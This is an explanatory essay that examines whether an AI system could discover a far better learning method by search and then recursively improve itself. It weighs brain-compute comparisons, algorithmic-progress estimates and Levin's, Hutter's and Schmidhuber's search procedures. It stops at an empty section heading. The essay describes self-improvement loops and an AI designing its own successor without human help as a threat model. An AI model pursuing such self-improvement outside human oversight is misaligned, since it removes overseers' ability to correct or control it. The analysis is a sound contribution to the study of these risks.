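# Could an AI system find a far more powerful learning method by search, then improve itself with compute?

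## What the scenario claims and the terms needed to judge it

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program acquires an ability from examples or practice rather than from rules a programmer wrote. People have designed nearly all the learning methods in use today, mostly by varying earlier ones and keeping what worked. In the scenario, an AI system takes over this design work. It generalises from known techniques, samples new ones and finds a method far better than any human design. Once it has enough compute (processor time, in practice on specialised chips), it applies the method to itself and improves quickly.

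This scenario is one form of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. The idea was abstract and futuristic for most of its history, but Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that current systems' abilities in programming, mathematics and research now make it seem plausible. It has not happened yet. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from the company that makes the Claude models, sets the threshold at an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and says today's systems have not reached it.

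The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He left the mechanism open, writing of the later machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" A search over learning methods is one possible mechanism, and it requires less of the initial system than Good assumed, since the system need only be good at finding learning methods. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky also called Good's starting condition sufficient but "much too strong".

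Spelled out, the scenario makes five claims:

1. A learning method much better than today's exists.
2. Some process that generates candidate methods can reach it.
3. A test can recognise it as better once it turns up.
4. The available compute is enough to run those tests and then to train a full-sized system with the new method.
5. The system that results finds further improvements faster than its predecessor did.

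The scenario requires all five claims to be true. Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole scenario about a one in three chance. The claims also affect one another. A generator that proposes good candidates needs fewer tests and so less compute, while a reliable test that takes little compute can make up for a generator that proposes mostly bad ones.

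People who disagree about the scenario often have different items on this list in mind. Zitong Yang, who had just finished a Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI, said in an interview for *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026, *Der Spiegel*) that the real gap is verification. A system that can't tell whether its own invention is any good may stop improving after the first round. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, doubts that a system would have the resources. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* he argues that it would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test the result exhaustively in the real world. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia told Schlak that he sees about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and 50% within five. He is not a neutral forecaster, since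 he co-founded a company to build it, but his odds are lower than the excitement around the topic might suggest.

### What a learning method consists of

A learning method is the full recipe for how a system learns. It includes the architecture (the form of the function that turns inputs into outputs), the objective (the quantity that training is meant to lower or raise), the update rule (how the system changes after each example) and how its data are chosen. A very small neural network can illustrate all four.

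A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. Take one with two layers. The input $x$ is a list of numbers, say the brightness of each pixel in a picture. The first layer multiplies $x$ by a table of weights $W$ and replaces every negative result with zero. The second layer multiplies what is left, $h$, by another set of weights $v$ and adds everything up to give a prediction $p$:

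$$h = \max(0, Wx), \qquad p = v \cdot h$$

That is the architecture. For the objective, take half the squared gap between the prediction and the right answer $y$. The update rule is gradient descent: for each weight, work out the slope of the objective with respect to that weight, and move the weight a small step downhill. With $e = y - p$ for the error, the steps come out as

$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\, e\, h, \qquad W \leftarrow W + \eta\, e\,(v \odot s)\,x^{\top}$$

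where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, $s$ is 1 for each entry of $h$ above zero and 0 elsewhere, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The error reaches $W$ only by way of $v$, working backwards from the output, which is why the technique has the name backpropagation.

Suppose, for example, that every quantity is a single number, with $x = 2$, $W = 0.5$, $v = 3$ and a correct answer of 4. Then $h = 1$, the prediction is 3 and the error is 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the rule changes $v$ to 3.01 and $W$ to 0.56, and the next prediction is about 3.37, which is closer to 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the same rule changes $v$ to 3.1 and $W$ to 1.1, and the next prediction is 6.82, which is further from 4 than the first prediction was.

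A search could change almost any of this. It could add layers, let inputs multiply one another, choose an objective that penalizes large errors less, rescale every gradient to the same length, or present easy examples before hard ones. Ordinary training changes $W$ and $v$ but leaves the rules fixed. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots, reserves the term "meta-level update" for a change to the mechanism, such as its objective or update rule, that the system retains for later rounds of improvement. Meta-learning is a related, older term for training in which an outer process improves an inner learner's learning rule.

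Such a recipe fits on half a page of code. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) wrote learning methods as programs with three parts: Setup fixes the starting weights and constants, Predict computes the output, and Learn changes the weights once the right answer is known. In one experiment, their evolutionary search found a two-layer network with backpropagation, in 14 instructions. They made this easier by allowing only the operations such a network needs and by labelling the data with networks of the same form. The program passed the test even though it differs slightly from the textbook method. Its step for $W$ matches the formula above, but its step for $v$ uses $s$ where the formula has $h$, so each weight in $v$ moves in the right direction by the wrong amount.

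### The parts of a search

The search space is the set of candidate methods that a search can express. If a much better method lies outside that space, the search cannot find it, however long it runs. Real and colleagues' widest space was enormous, containing programs built from 65 operations, most of them school mathematics, but it still excluded some methods. Each program handled one example at a time, which ruled out both techniques that process examples in batches and convolution, the standard way to find the same small pattern anywhere in an image. A fixed loop supplied the examples, so no program could choose its own data.

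The proposer generates the candidates. It may be a random generator, an evolutionary process that copies and alters earlier candidates, or a trained model, such as a language model that writes code. The evaluator is the test that scores each candidate, usually a training run followed by a measurement on examples not used in training. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) divides a round of improvement in much the same way, into candidate generation, selection and commitment, and does not assume that an accepted change is an improvement. A candidate can score well by luck, or because it does well on the test but on little else.

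The hit rate is therefore the share of proposed candidates that are actual improvements of a stated size. Real and colleagues measured something close to it for a random proposer. They tested how often a random program beat a hand-designed learner at linear regression, which is about the simplest learning problem. About one in ten million programs did, even after they had narrowed the space to the necessary operations.

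Whether odds of one in ten million are hopeless depends on how much computing time each test takes. At the top speed that Real and colleagues reached, 10,000 programs per second on one processor core, ten million tests take about 17 minutes. If each test were a one-hour training run, they would take one machine more than 1,100 years. Searches therefore rely on proxy tasks, which are small, fast experiments that stand in for full-scale training. Real and colleagues shrank images of 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256 numbers for the search, then used the full images for the final comparison. A proxy task is useful only to the extent that the candidates that win on it also win at full size, which is not guaranteed.

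### Two meanings of "more powerful"

A better method may reach the same ability with less compute. The usual measure of this is the compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function $f(C)$, such that the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ performs as well as the old one with compute $C$. If the multiplier is 10, a training run that would have cost $100 million costs $10 million.

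That is a lot of money, but the time saved may be less than it sounds. The compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on paths beyond human-level AI. At that pace, the old method would match a single tenfold gain in about 20 months, provided that budgets kept growing.

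Gundlach and colleagues write $f(C)$ rather than $f$ because the multiplier can change with the size of the training run, a property known as scale dependence. They compared the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter level. They extrapolate that it would have needed about 77 times as much at the training budgets of 2017. That last figure rests on a fitted curve, because the networks they tested were tiny, with at most 29 million weights. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) pictures ability as a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which some innovations raise and others make steeper. An innovation that makes the line steeper has a multiplier that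 keeps growing with scale, and it may show no advantage at all when compute is small.

Methods that pay off only at large scale are a problem for the claim about compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that developers short of compute would have no incentive to look for such methods, and could not validate one if they found it. A search that relies on tests that use little compute might therefore discard the best discovery available.

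"More powerful" can also mean having abilities that the old method cannot reach with any practical amount of compute. For example, without the step that replaces negatives with zero, the two layers of the small network above reduce to a single weighted sum of the inputs, however large $W$ is. Such a model can separate two classes only with a flat boundary, no matter how long it is trained. Real and colleagues included both kinds of model among their baselines for telling apart pairs of digits in photographs of house numbers. Guessing gives about 50% on this task, while a linear model scored 60% and a two-layer network 85%.

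Genewein and colleagues allow for both kinds of gain. A new paradigm might make learning far more efficient in data or energy, or it might remove basic limits on what current architectures can compute. They consider it nearly impossible to predict which. The word "affordable" blurs the distinction a little, because a billionfold gain in efficiency is in practice a new ability for anyone with a limited budget. The distinction still matters to an evaluator because a more efficient way to reach a known ability will show up on existing tests, but a new ability may need a new test.

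### One discovery or a continuing loop

The scenario needs both a discovery at least as large as the Transformer and a loop in which each discovery speeds up the next. After the Transformer, people went on doing research much as before. Anthropic counts the Transformer among a handful of ideas that changed the field and arrived years apart, with incremental work in between.

For the system to keep improving itself, the new method must help it search for further methods. A method that trains image classifiers with a tenth of the compute would not make a language model better at proposing new methods. A method that trains better language models could improve the model making the proposals, and one that only trains them with less compute could free compute for more tests. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this distinction to Yudkowsky's early work, which reserved the term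 recursive self-improvement for gains in a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance on tasks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that the loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and the computers they share, and not only inside one machine that rewrites its own code, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

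The loop's central quantity, from Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much further improvement a system gets by putting its gains back into improving itself. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, where the key number, $k$, was the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. The reaction dies away if $k$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. If $k$ is well below 1 for an AI system, the system makes its discovery, finds a few smaller gains and stops, which he called an intelligence fizzle. The usual argument for this outcome is that search spaces are exponentially large and the easiest improvements are found first. A value just above 1 gives steady growth like that of the world economy, and a value far above 1 gives an explosion. In his version of the explosion, an AI system rewrites its own software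 or acquires orders of magnitude more hardware, which is close to the present scenario.

The reactor example also shows why delay matters. The pile ran at $k = 1.0006$ and doubled its output every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons came late. With the same $k$ and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky said he meant the reactor as an illustration, not as an argument by analogy. Still, an AI system that must wait for a long training run before it can use each discovery also faces a delay, and the speed of the self-improvement loop depends on that wait as well as on the size of the gains. If better algorithms alone kept progress accelerating while the stock of hardware stayed fixed, researchers would call it a software intelligence explosion. Whether that could happen depends largely on how well additional thinking can make up for a shortage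 of experiments. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

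## Whether a much better learning method exists to be found

Hardly anyone doubts that some better learning method exists. The Transformer dates from 2017, and it would be a strange coincidence if people had found the best possible method after a few decades of trying. But the scenario requires a method that would get far more out of the compute an AI system already has. Mathematics does not settle whether one exists. The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a method that is best on every conceivable problem, but a method only has to be good at the problems this world contains. The evidence comes instead from the human brain, which seems to learn with far less data and power than a machine, and from the size of the gains from earlier discoveries.

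### The argument from the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, made a detailed version of the case in 2025. He begins by pointing out that people invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design. Farming is a poor example, since hunter-gatherers were already managing wild plants. But an aptitude for rocketry brought no advantage on the African savannah, so evolution cannot have built that knowledge into the brain, and people must have learned it.

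The human genome also has little room for a design of the brain, since its roughly 25,000 genes must specify the rest of the body too. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, estimates that the genome could encode at most about $10^9$ bits, or 125 megabytes. An adult brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses, the connections whose strengths change as it learns. Even at one bit per synapse, the genome could describe only one connection in 100,000. It must therefore encode a procedure for growing and adjusting connections, which is a learning method.

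The brain's learning method looks fairly uniform. The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, consists of about 100 million similar units, each with about six layers. Byrnes regards the whole sheet as one general learning algorithm that starts out more or less random. Evolution also had little time to work on whatever separates people from chimpanzees. Nobody knows how the algorithm works. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do, and the simulations built on those theories are toy models. Byrnes concludes that a very different kind of learning method remains to be discovered.

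Byrnes's argument is hard to dismiss up to this point, but he goes on to make two claims that his premises don't establish. He thinks the method has a "simple(ish) core", and he guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system with it from scratch, using a thousandth of the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. A design of 125 megabytes is small compared with a brain but enormous compared with the half-page programs that Real and colleagues evolved. It would be about three million lines of source code, which could hold one deep idea or thousands of separate tricks. A thousandth of GPT-4's compute is also only about a fiftieth of what Forethought thinks a human brain performs while it learns, so Byrnes's guess depends on the brain doing much less useful computing than that.

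### The brain's advantage in numbers

Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes $10^{24}$ operations (single additions or multiplications), or about $10^{15}$ a second over 30 years. Another rough estimate is $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which cost around $200,000 to run in mid-2025.

The figure for a frontier training run in 2026 has to be extrapolated. GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, mostly in 2022. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites a trend of 4.5-fold growth a year in the largest runs, but predicts something nearer 3.5-fold from then on. Four years of growth at those rates gives between $3 \times 10^{27}$ and $8 \times 10^{27}$ operations. That is as much computation as a human brain does in 3,000 to 27,000 lifetimes, depending on the estimate used for the brain.

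The gap in data is also large. In *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022), the neuroscientist and AI researcher Beren Millidge calculated that a person reading nonstop for 80 years at 250 words a minute would read about 10 billion words. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a thousand times as many. Training the model also took far more energy than a brain uses. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* gives a figure of 30.84 million hours of chip time, which at 700 watts a chip comes to about 22 million kilowatt-hours. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts and uses about 5,000 kilowatt-hours in 30 years.

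These ratios overstate the brain's advantage, because a language model comes out of training with a working knowledge of law, medicine and dozens of languages, which no person has. If one training run is equivalent to educating a thousand different specialists, the gap in compute falls from a factor of thousands to somewhere between 3 and 27. AI systems also now prove theorems that generations of mathematicians could not. The brain is therefore evidence that learning could take less compute and data, but weaker evidence that it could reach greater abilities. Byrnes would disagree, because he expects that no language model will ever found a company and build it up to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, whereas people do this sort of thing regularly.

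### Evolution, culture and the complexity of the cortex

A common objection to the comparison is that it counts only learning after birth. Evolution shaped brains for hundreds of millions of years, and on this view that was the brain's real pre-training (the long first phase of training, in which a language model learns from a mass of general text). But the genome can pass on only about $10^9$ bits to a baby, while pre-training adjusts hundreds of billions of weights in a large model. A few well-chosen bits can still matter a great deal, for instance by making babies attend to faces and speech. Even so, evolution looks more like the search that found the learning method than like a first round of training with it. If so, the brain is still evidence that the method exists, but a blind search took hundreds of millions of years to find it.

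Culture complicates the comparison too. A physics student learns from textbooks that distil the work of many people. Roughly 100 billion humans have ever lived, and at $10^{24}$ operations each, their combined learning comes to $10^{35}$ operations, far beyond any training run. If the achievement is inventing science rather than learning it, one lifetime is the wrong unit. Byrnes's best answer is Nicaraguan Sign Language, a full grammatical language that deaf children created without having one to copy. He thinks a language model trained on no human language would not produce one. In 2017 Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel got simulated agents to develop a simple code for coordinating tasks, but that code falls far short of the children's language.

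Researchers still disagree about how complicated the cortex is. The earliest artificial neural network, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943, treated a neuron as an on-off switch (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Real neurons do more than that. Nautilus' *Why AI lags behind the human brain in computational power* reports that researchers needed an artificial network with seven layers of 128 units each to reproduce the behaviour of one cortical neuron. If every neuron does that much useful work, the estimate of $10^{24}$ operations is too low and the brain's advantage in compute shrinks. But a component can be hard to simulate even if its role is simple. Simulating a transistor exactly also takes a lot of computing, though in a processor it acts as a switch. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, notes that artificial networks with drastically simplified neurons still produce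 humanlike output, which suggests to many scientists that the details don't matter.

Millidge goes further and thinks deep learning researchers have already worked out much of what the cortex does. His 2022 figures give this some support. The brain's main language areas take up perhaps 6% of the cortex and contain 400 to 700 billion synapses, about as many as the 540 billion weights of PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time. OpenAI's Whisper used only 1.2 billion weights to transcribe speech almost as well as people do, while the auditory cortex has at least 700 billion synapses, though it also does much else.

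Even so, Millidge thinks the brain probably uses data better, and believes that learning algorithms better than backpropagation exist. Animals can seek out the experience they need, whereas a language model takes whatever text comes next. Evolution also constantly favored brains that could learn from little data, while AI developers had until then been limited mainly by compute. He allows that the brain may instead make up for scarce data with an excess of connections. Others who know the brain think the missing ingredient lies outside the cortex, in older regions that handle drives and habits, and expect human-level AI to be a language model with parts added. A search that starts from known techniques would be much more likely to find such parts than to find a wholly different algorithm.

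### A ceiling that different architectures share

Since 2017, researchers have built several alternatives to the Transformer, including Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM (an update of LSTM). They process text in quite different ways but roughly match the Transformer without clearly beating it. Some people infer that the same limit applies to all of these designs, so only more compute and data will bring large gains.

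These systems may well share a limit, but they also all learn by gradient descent to predict the next token of much the same text. The limit could come from any of these shared features, and a learner without them might not have it.

As a partial test, Gundlach and colleagues took a modern Transformer and undid four improvements made after 2017. The older version needed more compute, but as compute grew, its error fell at almost the same rate as the modern version's. The LSTM's error fell at a clearly different rate, so the architecture can matter a good deal. They also cite 2022 work by Ben Sorscher and others, in which a good enough rule for discarding training examples made error fall exponentially as the data grew, instead of by the usual power law, under which each further tenfold increase brings a smaller absolute gain. A search that varied only the architecture could keep running into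 the shared limit without revealing its cause.

### How large past jumps were

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the standard estimate of past progress. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted them to a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error $L$ from its number of weights $N$ and the amount of training data $D$:

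$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the error that no amount of training would remove, and the other letters are constants. To represent better methods, they replaced $N$ and $D$ with "effective" quantities that grow by a fixed percentage each year. A newer model then performs as if it had more weights and more data than it has. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N$ times $D$, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two growth rates. If effective weights and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

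Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that better methods halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, but the uncertainty is wide. One version of their paper gives a 95% range of about 5 to 14 months, and another gives a 90% range of about 2 to 22. Over the whole period, the central estimate implies that the compute needed fell about 22,000-fold, although growth in compute contributed even more to performance.

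This trend is smooth partly because the formula assumes steady growth. Ho and colleagues also tried versions that let the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change, as they would if a discovery made the line steeper, and these fit the data nearly as well. So the results are consistent with either a steady stream of small improvements or a few large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to tell the two apart by running the experiments themselves. When they added up what they could account for, at the compute budgets of 2023, they got a gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM. It breaks down as

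$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}360$$

The factor of 352 comes from the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer. The factor of 3.7 comes from a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text. The other improvements counted contribute a combined factor of 2.6. Because the factors multiply, it is fair to divide the credit by their logarithms, which gives 72% to the Transformer and 88% to the Transformer and the correction together. Both gains increase with scale. With about a million times less compute, the whole decade of progress might have amounted to only a factor of 20.

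The figure of 352 is an extrapolation from very small models, and a small error in the slope of the LSTM's line would change it a lot. Nobody tuned LSTMs at large scale as carefully as people later tuned Transformers. When Gundlach and colleagues vary the difference in slope by 25% either way, the two big items still account for most of the gain, so that finding is more secure than the size of the total gain.

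Their results also show how a single discovery can look like continuous progress. The compute multiplier for a series of ever larger Transformers grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but stays at 2 when measured against a plain Transformer. The growth comes from bigger compute budgets, which increase the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, and not from any improvement in method within the series. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* takes this as weak evidence against projecting past rates of progress into the future at all.

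Rates since 2023 are even less certain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model has fallen 16-fold to 60-fold a year. A commenter objected that the result depends on models that were easy to catch up with, such as Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

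### One core or many parts

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether intelligence depends on a few deep insights. Yudkowsky thought it did, and that a single project could therefore pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought that capable minds, like capable economies, depend mostly on a large stock of knowledge and many modest innovations, which competitors build separately and borrow from one another.

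In language models, the Transformer's share of the gains fits Yudkowsky's picture, and the importance of data fits Hanson's. Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), thinks that better data matters far more than nearly all recent improvements to architecture and training rules. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that separated the effects of models and data by combining old and new models with old and new text. The old text was the kind that OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019, web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The new text came from the whole web, filtered by a program trained to predict which pages would help. Taken at face value, the result means that most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from the text, though the paper calls that reading naive. The result does not contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because they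 measured how well models predict a fixed body of text, and better training data would barely show up on such a test.

Byrnes returned to the question in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026. Leaving aside the Transformer and the 2022 correction, he estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 for the original. He splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for better data. He thinks this suggests that researchers get close to the limit of an approach fairly quickly, after which a large gain requires a new approach. He says he has never trained a language model. Dario Amodei, who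 runs Anthropic and sees results that outsiders don't, has described faster progress. In 2025 he wrote that leading companies regularly find compute multipliers, often of about 1.2, sometimes about 2 and occasionally about 10. He guessed that the total gain was about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some hardware gains twice.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks a much better learning method, if one exists, is unlikely to take the world by surprise. He argues that someone will build a very powerful AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. Profits attract effort, so people find, sell and improve the weaker version first. Yudkowsky replied that a weaker version always exists but may be useless. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the pile was almost able to, yet it produced next to no power. The Wright brothers built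 prototypes before the Flyer, their first powered aeroplane, but these were not just slower versions of it.

Byrnes adds that valuable ideas sometimes go undiscovered for a long time. Suitcases went without wheels for decades. Mathematicians have worked on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, for well over a century without settling it, even with a million-dollar prize on offer for part of that time. He also thinks a new approach would attract little notice until it could do something language models can't, and by then it would be nearly finished. He estimates that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years.

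Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research finds this last step unconvincing. He points out that the core of a modern language model would fit into a 30-page guide, yet getting from there to today's systems took years of work. He expects the first version of a brainlike method to be perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain. It would run on a large cluster, probably in combination with a language model, and would be doing a good part of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. A related argument is that evolution proceeds by small steps that each have to be useful, so partial versions of the brain's method must have worked. But this applies only to the order in which evolution added the parts. Engineers who added them in a different order might have nothing that worked until the last part was in, as if they were copying a steam engine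 piece by piece.

The Transformer is the best available test case, and on the whole it favours Christiano. Even in very small models it had about an eightfold advantage over the LSTM, so people could see that it was better years before its advantage reached 352-fold. But they could see this only because the method that won at large scale also happened to be ahead at small scale. A method that pays off only at large scale would have no weaker version worth selling, and people may already have tried one at small scale and discarded it.

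### How far efficiency could rise

Forethought has also tried to estimate where improvement would have to stop. Its starting point is a future AI system that can do all the work of AI researchers, which it assumes would take $10^{28}$ operations to train. That is about four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than a human lifetime of learning. Allowing for uncertainty, the paper puts the gap at two to six. It then lists the ways in which a learner could do better than a person:

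| Improvement on human learning | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Much more data for each connection | 10 to 100,000 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 |

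The first row is based on the rule of thumb that a Transformer should be trained on about 20 tokens per weight. A brain has around $10^{14}$ synapses but takes in only about $10^9$ pieces of data in 30 years, counting one per second. By that rule, the brain is far too big for the data it gets, and a smaller learner with more data could match it with much less compute. No one knows whether the rule applies to brains.

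Multiplying the rows gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowers the top figure to 10 because some of the gains probably overlap, then adds the gap between the AI system and the human, for a total of 6 to 16. It describes these numbers as largely guesswork. They are also much bigger than any gain on record. The largest it cites is a hundredfold gain, over three years, in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2.

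The three rows about data account for more than half of the range at the top end. The row closest to the discovery in the scenario, a fundamentally better learning algorithm, contributes a factor of 30 at most. The gap between machines and people is therefore the more promising part of the estimate for a single large discovery, since the brain shows that an improvement is possible there. One more advance as large as the Transformer would close a gap of two orders of magnitude, but a gap of six would take between two and three. The Transformer's gain reached a factor of 352 only with training runs of 2023 size.

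## Searching all programs: what theory guarantees and what it costs

If a much better learning method exists and can be written as a computer program, a machine could find it without any insight by trying every program. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s how to organise such a search so that it is guaranteed never to get stuck and to waste as little time as possible, but it would still take far too long to be practical.

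### Levin's universal search

Some programs run forever, and no general procedure can determine beforehand which ones will. A machine that ran programs one after another would therefore eventually get stuck on one. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin avoided this problem by running all programs side by side. A program of $l$ bits gets a $2^{-l}$ share of the machine's time, so each extra bit halves the share.

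Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, describes a version that works in rounds:

1. Set a small time limit $T$.
2. Give each program of $l$ bits at most $2^{-l}\,T$ steps, which must cover both running it and checking its output.
3. Stop if an output passes the check.
4. Otherwise double $T$ and start again.

A program of $l$ bits that needs $t$ steps gets enough time once $T$ reaches $2^l \times t$, and the whole search takes roughly that many steps. The earlier rounds only double the total, because each is half as long as the next.

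On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the search for a program that needs 1,000 steps takes about a second if the program is 20 bits long. At 40 bits it takes 13 days, and at 60 bits more than 36,000 years.

For a fixed program, though, the factor $2^l$ stays the same however large the problem gets. If some 40-bit program is the fastest way to factor large numbers, Levin's search takes about a trillion times as long as that program, whether the number has ten digits or ten thousand. The search's running time therefore grows no faster than the best program's, even though nobody has to know in advance what that program is. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, remark that this sounds too good to be true, and that the catch is that the constant is astronomically large.

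### Why the search needs a good check

Levin had in mind problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but proposed factors can be checked by multiplying them together and comparing the result with the original number. A wrong answer never passes, and the check takes almost no time.

A learning method has no check like this. Each test is a training run, so the factor of $2^l$ multiplies far more than a thousand steps. The score is also noisy, so a worthless program can pass by luck, and the search tests a vast number of worthless programs before it reaches a good one. If one in a million of them passes, a search for a 40-bit method could turn up about a million false discoveries before the real one, and Levin's procedure stops at the first program that passes. Achille and Soatto restrict their theorems to tasks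 with a known verifier or reward, and leave aside the harder case in which the system must also learn what counts as success.

### Hutter's algorithm

Levin's factor of $2^l$ applies to every problem the search solves. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaced it with a factor of 5 plus a start-up time. His algorithm starts from an exact specification of the problem, which can be a slow program that gives the right answers. It spends 10% of its time generating every possible proof, in order of length, and keeping those that show that some program always gives the same answers as the specification within a stated time. It spends another 10% computing these time limits for the given input, and the remaining 80% running whichever program currently has the lowest limit.

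For any program $p$ that provably solves the problem within time $t_p(x)$ on input $x$, the algorithm's total time is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

where $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to compute the limit itself, and $d_p$ and $c_p$ do not depend on $x$. Hutter's example is multiplying two tables of $n \times n$ numbers. The school method takes about $2n^3$ steps, and a cleverer one takes some multiple of $n^{2.81}$. He did not know whether one existed that needed only about $n^2 \log n$. If it does exist, and has a proof, his algorithm already matches it to within a factor of 5 on large enough tables.

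"Large enough" can mean extremely large, because the constant $c_p$ is at least $2^L$, where $L$ is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about as much information as 125 characters of text, $c_p$ is more than $10^{300}$ steps. Schmidhuber, who supervised Hutter's work, wrote that constants beyond $2^{500}$ do not even make sense within this universe.

Even with unlimited time, the algorithm would be of little use for finding a far more powerful learning method. Hutter notes that his theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems, and "learn well from whatever text there is" is one. Someone could specify an existing learning method exactly and have the algorithm look for a faster program that produces the same trained network. That might save compute, but it could not produce a network that had learned something different.

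### Reusing earlier solutions

Levin's and Hutter's procedures both start from scratch on each problem. The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, works through a sequence of tasks and stores the program that solved each one. On a new task, it spends half its time testing programs that extend the most recent successful one. It spends the other half on new programs, which can still call or copy stored programs. A program can also change the probabilities with which the search picks its remaining instructions, so the system can learn to search better.

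The guarantee for OOPS uses a program's probability where Levin used its length. If a program solves the task in $k$ steps, and the search currently gives it probability $P$, then OOPS finds a solution within about $8k/P$ steps. The factor of 8 matters little, but the search can be very slow when $1/P$ is large. Earlier solutions can reduce $1/P$ if they have something in common with the new one.

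Schmidhuber tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves. After a week on a personal computer, the system had solved it for no more than three disks. He then started it on an easier task, writing a row of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. It found a general program for this in about a third of a day, and a general solver for Hanoi two or three days later. The solver was ten instructions long and solved the puzzle for 30 disks, which takes more than a billion moves.

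The first three of the ten instructions raised the probabilities of the instructions in the earlier program, which made the rest of the solver about a thousand times easier to find. This is a small but complete case of a system improving its own search. It worked partly because Schmidhuber chose an easier task whose solution also had to call itself, and raised the starting probabilities of instructions he expected to be useful. OOPS does not invent easier tasks for itself, and working through a badly chosen sequence of tasks can take longer than solving the final task alone.

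### The Gödel machine

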